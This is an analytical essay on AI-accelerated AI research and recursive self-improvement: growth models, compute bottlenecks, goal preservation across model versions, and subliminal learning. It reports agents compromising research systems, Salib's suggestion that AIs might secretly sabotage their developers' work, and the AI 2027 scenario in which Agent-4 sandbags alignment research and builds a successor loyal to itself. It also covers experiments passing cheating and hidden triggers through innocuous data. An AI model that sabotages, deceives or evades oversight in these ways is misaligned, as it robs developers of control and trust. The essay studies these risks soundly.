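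METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speedup must therefore come from people getting more done. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

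Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, by METR's account, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern if the information would help them, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

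Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The published evidence supports some acceleration at Anthropic fairly well, but gives much less support for a figure of exactly two, or of 80%.

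Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

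### Can the models judge what to try next?

Programming skill would not improve AI very quickly if it were always applied to the wrong problems. To do more than carry out instructions, models need what researchers call taste, which is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean.

Anthropic tested a small part of this using records of its own researchers at work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that was unproductive for a while. It gave various models the session up to that moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

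The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the choice was easy to beat. Anthropic reports in a footnote that when it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Which figure matters more depends on how often researchers go wrong. If a model wins 64% of the time at weak moments and 20% at strong ones, weak moments would have to make up more than two thirds of the total for it to win half the time overall. That seems a lot for experienced researchers. The improvement from 51% to 64% is evidence about the trend, but neither figure suggests that Anthropic should have let Claude steer the research in April. A model could still be useful by warning researchers when they are about to waste time.

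Claude judges both this test and the success of coding sessions, so a bias towards models' ideas could inflate Anthropic's results. The 20% figure is somewhat reassuring, because a judge that always favoured models would not have sided with the researchers four times out of five. But a company that let models decide which of their own ideas to keep would depend heavily on the judge being fair, and EURISKO's H59 showed how quickly a loop can exploit a flawed score.

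### The work that people still do

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company classified its agents' text output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August, even though output had grown in every category since January. In July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after agents had compromised its research systems.

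Anthropic describes much the same division. Claude can often work out how to reach a goal, but people choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People also review code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it. Having Claude review the code too relieves the bottleneck, but Claude may overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

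Anthropic argues that progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never develops good judgment about which research directions to pursue. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between consists of making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. If choosing a direction is only a few per cent of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research than before.

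The argument is sound, but it implies a limit on the speedup. If directing research originally took 5% of a researcher's time, AI could make the researcher at most 20 times faster, even if it made everything else instantaneous. In practice the limit would be lower, because experiments take time and compute even when nobody has to write the code for them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

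## Whether the loop speeds up or fades: a growth model with numbers

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The pace could keep rising, stay at its new level or fall back, depending on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

Yudkowsky put the question in similar terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking what the returns are on "cognitive reinvestment", the thinking a mind devotes to improving its own thinking. He looked for evidence in areas such as the evolution of the human brain but didn't arrive at a number. Others have since tried to estimate one by adapting a model that economists already used for research in general.

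### The model

The model has three parts:

1. Research effort improves software, which here means everything about an AI system except its hardware. The usual measure is efficiency, the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do.
2. Better software supplies more research labour. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

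The return parameter *r* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

With hardware fixed, *r* determines whether the loop speeds up:

1. To double efficiency, the total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
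2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
3. Efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so twice as many AI researchers are doing that research.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 2 times | the same | 0.71 times |
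| Second doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 8 years | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Total time for five doublings | 15.5 years | 2.5 years | 16.9 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 512 years | 5 years | 19.8 months |

At *r* = 0.5 the AI researchers keep improving, but the loop fades. At *r* = 1 progress is exponential, with a constant doubling time. At *r* = 2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that their total length never exceeds 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely efficient before the end of the second year.

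That can't happen. By the twentieth doubling, software would be a million times as efficient as at the start, and the doubling would take about six hours, too short to train and test a large model. Efficiency also has a ceiling, because a chip performs a limited number of operations per second and any useful task needs a minimum number of operations. As software approaches that ceiling, *r* has to fall. The model doesn't determine where the ceiling is, and efficiency could grow a great deal before reaching it.

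The economist Charles Jones published the underlying equation in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it like this:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, *A*. *E* is the research effort at that moment, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall speed. A larger *β* means ideas get harder to find more quickly. *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The return parameter is *λ*/*β*.

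The rule for doubling times assumes that *λ* is 1. Otherwise the exponent becomes *λ*(1/*r* − 1). The dividing line stays at *r* = 1, but growth speeds up or slows down more gradually. With *r* = 2 and *λ* = 0.5, the doublings take 38 months in total instead of 20.

### Estimates of *r*

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish is a free chess program, and its developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Epoch AI worked out how much extra computing time would have brought the same gain, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Its central estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the data don't rule out a value above it.

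Epoch AI also made estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. For each field, Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. The corresponding figure for the whole US economy is about 0.3, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

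Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has worked on the question with several colleagues. Tadepalli lists two of their 2025 results: a range of 1 to 4 from a comparison of several fields, with Eth, and a central estimate of 1.2 from image recognition, with Houlden. The list also includes estimates by Ho and Whitfill for image recognition and language models. The last column here applies the doubling rule to each central estimate:

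| Estimate | Field | *r* (range) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.15 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.89 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.87 times |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.72 times |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.96 times |

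Only one of the five ranges lies entirely above 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software has been improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5 times for small training runs to 10 times for all the methods that go into a model. Tadepalli estimates that research staff grows about 2.36 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of each efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth gives values of *r* from about 0.5 to 2.7, a range that includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes.

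Many of these estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run a model, but most of the data are about the compute needed to train one.

### When copies aren't enough

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

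Tadepalli's own model therefore has two conditions for an explosion. AI has to get cheaper to run, which supplies more AI researchers; otherwise, the same chips have to cover more work as AI takes over more tasks. AI also has to take over a growing share of research tasks, because the tasks that still need people would otherwise slow the rest of the research. Each condition has its own return parameter, and both parameters must exceed 1.

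The estimate for taking over tasks is high, at 3.45, but its range is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. It is based on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that longer tasks are harder. But choosing the next experiment may take a researcher only a few minutes, and when Anthropic's researchers had chosen well, Claude's suggestions beat theirs only about 20% of the time.

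The estimate for cheaper AI is the 1.07 in the table, so this condition is the more likely of the two to fail. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Growth exploded in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the hardware that experiments need.

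### Experiments need hardware as well as ideas

Adding AI researchers produces more training methods to test, but the tests all have to share the same chips. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Researchers might design better experiments, choose among them more carefully, or use small models to predict results in large ones.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, labour can't replace compute at all, and the higher the number, the more easily it can. The table shows how much research output grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equally important:

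| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, research output has a ceiling, which at 0.5 is twice the starting level. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software progress alone could then cause an explosion only if a constant number of human researchers could also cause one, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is *r* > 1. If it is exactly 1 and labour and compute matter equally, doubling the labour raises research output by a factor of only √2, so *r* has to exceed 2. If compute counts for two thirds, *r* has to exceed 3.

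Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest one can replace the other. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with this method, which is high enough for an explosion.

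But the companies' models were also growing, so each realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the scale of the largest models, instead of raw compute, the same data gave an elasticity of about zero. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, but the companies had not replaced experiments with people.

Counting experiments seems closer to how AI research works, but the data for it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They based the fraction on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong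 fraction would not affect the result if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate near zero could be badly off.

Other evidence for a bottleneck is that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. Epoch AI suggests that new hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which lead to better software. Some methods may also help only at large scale, so researchers with a fixed set of chips would never discover their value. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the effective return by about two thirds, to below 1.

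METR's report is evidence on the other side, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though its training compute grew no faster than before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that this counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. He still considers it plausible that compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace.

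I would add nothing to that cap from the doubling itself, since Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout.

 Nobody has yet observed the loop with a fixed set of chips, which is the case the model describes.

Hardware is also unlikely to stay fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop. It runs more slowly than the software loop, but it could let progress accelerate even if software alone can't sustain the acceleration.

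### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She starts with effective compute, which combines hardware and software in one number. In an example from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a model trained on twice the compute, with methods that need half as much for the same result, represents a fourfold increase in effective compute.

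1. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through compute multipliers, software advances that give the same capability for a fraction of the compute. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points of progress a year. If total progress doubles from 10 points to 20 and hardware still contributes 5, software has to contribute 15, three times as much as before. If software used to supply two thirds of the progress, it has to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
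2. Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes an uplift of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, keeping it up takes more labour than reaching it did, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10.

A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Cotra notes that this is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

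Small changes at the start of this calculation become large ones by the end. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, if AI caused the whole speedup and hardware and software used to contribute equally, the first two steps give:

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
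| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The 1.7 is Lifland and colleagues' figure for the part of the speedup that AI caused. With a range this wide, it means little that Cotra's 10 is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The squaring in step 2 is just as uncertain. If labour counts for only a third of research, tripling software progress takes 27 times the labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double output, so no amount would triple it. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, the need for experiments can't yet be limiting progress that severely. The calculation also assumes that each point on Anthropic's capability index represents an equal increase in effective compute, which nobody has established for the newest models.

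Step 3 has the best-supported direction, since all the evidence on research suggests that ideas get harder to find. Its size is a rough guess, and Cotra says a substantially higher or lower uplift is plausible.

### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.8

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code per person that Anthropic reported and estimates an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The square root assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the elasticity between code and other work is 1. Changing the elasticity has little effect on the uplift. If code and other work can hardly replace each other (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers would spend the time they saved on other work, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code. The uplift would be 2.75. If code can easily replace other work (an elasticity of 3), researchers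 would spend 95% of their time coding and would need a speedup of only 4.2 times. The uplift would then be 3.07.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. Kwa assumes 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. At 30% the uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. Wordier code lowers it too. In an early 2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as the middle of that range brings the uplift down to about 2. Making the rest of the work 1.3 times faster would raise the original 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 for coding agents alone.

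Kwa's and Cotra's figures conflict less than they seem to, because Kwa's covers the second quarter of 2026 and counts only help with code, while Cotra's covers the autumn and counts all of AI's help. Kwa also converts labour uplift into research speed, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. With this conversion, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If software supplies half of overall progress, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast, which is within METR's range. The two calculations conflict only if AI's help did not grow much between spring and autumn.

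### Telling compounding from a one-time jump

A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a single step up. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 5 points every half-year, and then AI began to help:

| Half-year | One-time gain | Lasting but steady speedup | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

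The columns are identical until the fourth half-year. METR's main result compares the period before October 2025 with the year after it, so it can show that the pace rose but is much weaker evidence of whether the pace is still rising.

Claude Mythos Preview had unusually high scores when it appeared in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or one exceptionally large training run. He proposed checking whether the next one or two models were also above the trend. METR's findings on training compute and on Anthropic's later internal models make a one-time gain less likely, but they don't distinguish a steady speedup from compounding.

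A speedup can also run out because AI helps with only part of the work, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can also improve the rest.

The pace of progress, after allowing for growth in compute and staff, is a better measure of whether the loop is speeding up than labour uplift. By Cotra's reasoning, uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at a steady doubled pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the adjusted pace keeps rising from one half-year to the next, the gains are compounding.

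Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived was 9% and rising. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point multiplies productivity by about four, and a 9% gain by 2.4. They published this in September 2026, before METR's report. Davidson infers from that report that each point now adds much more research labour than he had thought, so the 9% may already be too low.

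Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Their forecast doesn't depend entirely on compounding, since extending the recent pace in a straight line also gives a date before the end of that year. When they kept only the model runs that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May pushed the date back, because it implied slower growth than most of those runs had.

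Experiments could measure the compute bottleneck more directly than data on past spending can. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Labour can replace much of the compute if teams with a tenth of it make nearly as much progress, but not if their progress collapses. Developers could also publish more of what they already know. In September, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI for their own research, which in the model is the size of the automated workforce. Two months later, OpenAI published a figure of $2,400 a day for its median researcher, which provides a small part of that data.

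## Whether an AI's goals carry over to the next version

If recursive self-improvement speeds up, a developer could go through many versions of an AI in a short time, and small changes in its goals from one version to the next could add up. A goal here is whatever a system reliably works towards, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

Some people distinguish "easy" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a successor, from the "hard" kind, in which it modifies itself, and think that only the easy kind puts goals at risk. They argue that a successor is a different system and may have different goals, while an AI that modifies itself is still the same AI. But they define the hard kind to include only changes that preserve the system's memories and goals, so their claim is true by definition and doesn't help predict what a real change would do.

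An AI's changes to itself can go wrong even if it never builds a successor. A neural network's goals and knowledge depend on the same weights, which training adjusts together. Repeated training with SEAL made models forget what they had learned earlier, and training can also change behaviour by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow task made it misbehave in many others. Rules that an AI edits can also go wrong, as some of EURISKO's did.

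The risk to an AI's goals depends on how much of the old system is kept, which can vary whether the AI modifies itself or builds a successor. Even editing only its harness can affect its goals, because the harness includes the model's instructions. But if an agent builds a successor by copying its weights and harness to a second computer, the new system will behave as the old one did.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

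The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether a system would still behave as its makers intended after many generations of self-improvement. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes "drives", tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". These include the drives to improve themselves and to clarify their goals by writing them as a utility function, the kind of formula that a Gödel machine starts with.

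Omohundro also argued that such a system has reason to keep its goals as they are. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips would refuse an offer to change that goal to making staples. It would judge the offer by its present goal and predict that the change would lead to fewer paper clips. The argument doesn't require the machine to have any fondness for its own identity.

By the same reasoning, the machine should sometimes risk a change to its goals. Suppose it makes 100 paper clips a day, and an upgrade would double its output but might turn it into a staple maker. If the chance of that is *p*, the upgraded machine makes 200 × (1 − *p*) paper clips a day on average, which is an improvement as long as *p* is below 50%. If the upgrade multiplies output by 1,000, the machine should accept any risk below 99.9%. An agent that simply maximises its expected output would therefore accept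 a greater risk to its goals for a larger upgrade.

Clarifying a goal can also change it. Omohundro's talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how much each game matters. A utility function must specify this, so if the machine had not already settled it, the machine has to invent an answer.

The argument depends on the system acting as if it had stable goals. That is doubtful for today's language models, whose apparent preferences can change with a line in the prompt.

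### Salib's case for stopping

Omohundro's argument gives an AI reason both to improve itself and to be careful about doing so. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the reason for caution should usually outweigh the reason to improve. People fear a more capable AI because its goals may conflict with theirs, and a less capable AI has the same reason to fear it. Salib uses words like "fear" for convenience, and his argument requires only that AI systems act as if they had such feelings.

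Salib's main example goes like this:

1. A company trains an AI, called AI1, by rewarding it for making paper clips. AI1 earns the reward by bending wire, and ends up pursuing bending for its own sake.
2. AI1 considers training a more capable system, AI2, with exactly the same reward.
3. AI2 might discover that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, and end up pursuing casting.
4. By the measure they share, AI2 would be an improvement. By AI1's own goal, AI2 would be a stronger competitor for metal.
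5. AI1 can foresee this, so it doesn't build AI2.

Steps 1 and 3 are cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that correlated with the reward during training but differs from it. Salib describes a real case in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

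AI1 can't avoid the problem by retraining itself, because it might become AI2 and pursue casting. In a forum reply, Salib adds that the changed system would not want to change back, since it would protect its new goals. To prevent this, AI1 would have to read its own goals in its weights and monitor them as they changed, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Even if a successor has the right goal, Löb's theorem makes it hard to trust its proofs.

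An exact copy avoids the training problem but may still compete with the original. If AI1's goal is to maximise the amount of metal that AI1 bends, its copy might aim to maximise the amount that the copy bends. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

Salib then asks in what order AI will gain three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI with its maker's goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI develops these abilities in the same order, it will recognise the danger before it can build a better successor, and it will be able to build one before it knows how to align it. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence whether it continues.

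The plateau has not happened so far. GPT-4 could already explain this danger when Salib was writing, and much more capable models now do a large share of the work on their successors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress at Anthropic has sped up. This is evidence against the forecast of a plateau, but only weak evidence against the argument behind it, because today's models may not have the stable goals the argument depends on, and they don't decide whether their companies build a successor.

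### Why an AI might build one anyway

Salib's argument doesn't depend on an AI caring whether it survives. AI1 objects to AI2 because it wants metal bent, and it could object even if it didn't mind being switched off. The argument is weaker for a system whose goals end with its current task. A coding agent that aims only to finish today's assignment has no reason to refuse one that happens to improve the next model. Such systems may also come to dominate, because if some AIs hold back to protect their goals, the ones that don't will do the improving.

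Some improvements, such as a faster kernel that gives the same answers as the old one, are also unlikely to change an AI's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware would be fairly safe, but thinks that even a much faster version of the same mind might develop new goals.

An AI might also solve the alignment problem for itself. Salib responds that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too, since they can already improve AI. But an AI could have an easier time than people, because it could have a simpler goal to pass on and thousands of copies of itself to work on the problem. Its solution might also make the successor loyal only to the AI.

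For now, people decide whether an AI's goals carry over to the next version. Companies train models to follow instructions, then instruct them to work on the next model. Salib suggests that AIs opposed to building their successors could secretly stop the work, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code, and that this might save people from building something worse. But an AI that sabotages its developer's work has already escaped control, so it would be odd to rely on that for safety.

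Finally, an AI that was free to refuse might expect its rivals to go ahead. If a hostile AI2 is coming anyway, AI1 protects little by refusing. Salib expects AIs to cooperate better than people do, because they might show one another their code or predict what an exact copy would do, and there may be only a few of them at first. However, seeing another system's weights helps only if an AI can work out the system's goals from them, which AI1 couldn't do.

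### A scenario: Agent-4 builds Agent-5

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, works through several of these replies in detail. According to a later explanation, 2027 was the single most likely year in the forecasts behind it, while the median dates were somewhat later. The story shows how an AI with goals its makers didn't intend might build a successor loyal to itself, but its events are not evidence about real systems.

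In the AI 2027 scenario, an American company called OpenBrain trains each AI with help from the previous one. Agent-3 more or less tries to give Agent-4 the values in the company's written rules, but fails. The training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of questions it can't distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up aiming to advance AI research and gain influence, and treats the rules as an annoyance.

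OpenBrain then has Agent-4 design Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the same rules. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. It holds back on any alignment research that might expose the plan, and this nearly gets it caught. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover far more than its work requires.

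In one ending of the fictional scenario "AI 2027", a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, because the evidence that it is misaligned is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Quick fixes then remove the warning signs but not their cause.

Agent-4 now faces Salib's problem. Its goals are a mix of conflicting habits, and it doesn't know which to count as its real goals. But with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, it can postpone the question by designing Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaving the details for later. Once it understands its own weights, it rewrites many of them as readable code to produce Agent-5, which is partly a successor and partly a modified Agent-4.

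In the AI 2027 scenario, the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 fails because the intended goals don't carry over. Agent-4 then passes its own goals to its successor, which makes the next step dangerous. Preserving an AI's goals is good for people only if the goals were good to begin with, so a reliable way to preserve them would make it more important to get the early versions right.

The least certain part of the story is how quickly Agent-4 solves its own alignment problem. It takes about a month to do what human researchers have not managed in years. If that work took much longer, Agent-4 would have to choose between delaying Agent-5 and risking a successor it couldn't trust. Salib expects progress to stop when an AI faces that choice.

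### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Agent-4 passes on its goals on purpose. A model can also pass on traits when nothing in the training data seems to mention them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has five steps:

1. A prompt tells a model, called the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
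3. The researchers throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the owl more often than it did before.

The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when one came from GPT-4.1 and the other from the Qwen family. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights toward the other's, which can affect its answers on other subjects.

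In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 100,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that had been prompted to love cats. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

More worrying traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game by methods such as overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student partly learned this hidden rule, and answered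 in French 23.5% of the time for women's names and never for men's.

Students often inherit a teacher's traits inexactly. When Amjith and colleagues prompted a teacher to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers. They had picked up the teacher's focus on cats but not its dislike of them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher fond of emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did.

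### When the starting models differ

A new generation of models often begins from new weights, so it matters whether subliminal learning really needs a shared starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with number lists and small language models called Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The last two columns cover only students that beat every control, and give their gain in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, in percentage points:

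| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Sharing a starting model makes the effect much stronger and more reliable, but isn't necessary. Some of the largest gains between different models came after training so long that the student's general command of language deteriorated.

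Traits passed between models more easily when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Developers increasingly use this method, and with it a preference for bears carried over in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the student was learning from probabilities that included one for the word "bear", even where neither model wrote it. In related tests, removing animal names from what the student learned greatly weakened the effect, and almost eliminated it between two models of different sizes.

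Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't seem to be just an artifact of LoRA. Still, because the effect is sensitive to the prompt, it is hard to predict how much of a trait would survive in ordinary use.

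An AI that modifies itself may preserve unwanted traits better than one that builds a successor. A model that trains on its own output shares all its starting weights with its teacher, while a new model trained from scratch on the same output would probably pick up fewer of those traits. Screening the data won't reliably remove the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

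### Whether flaws fade or compound

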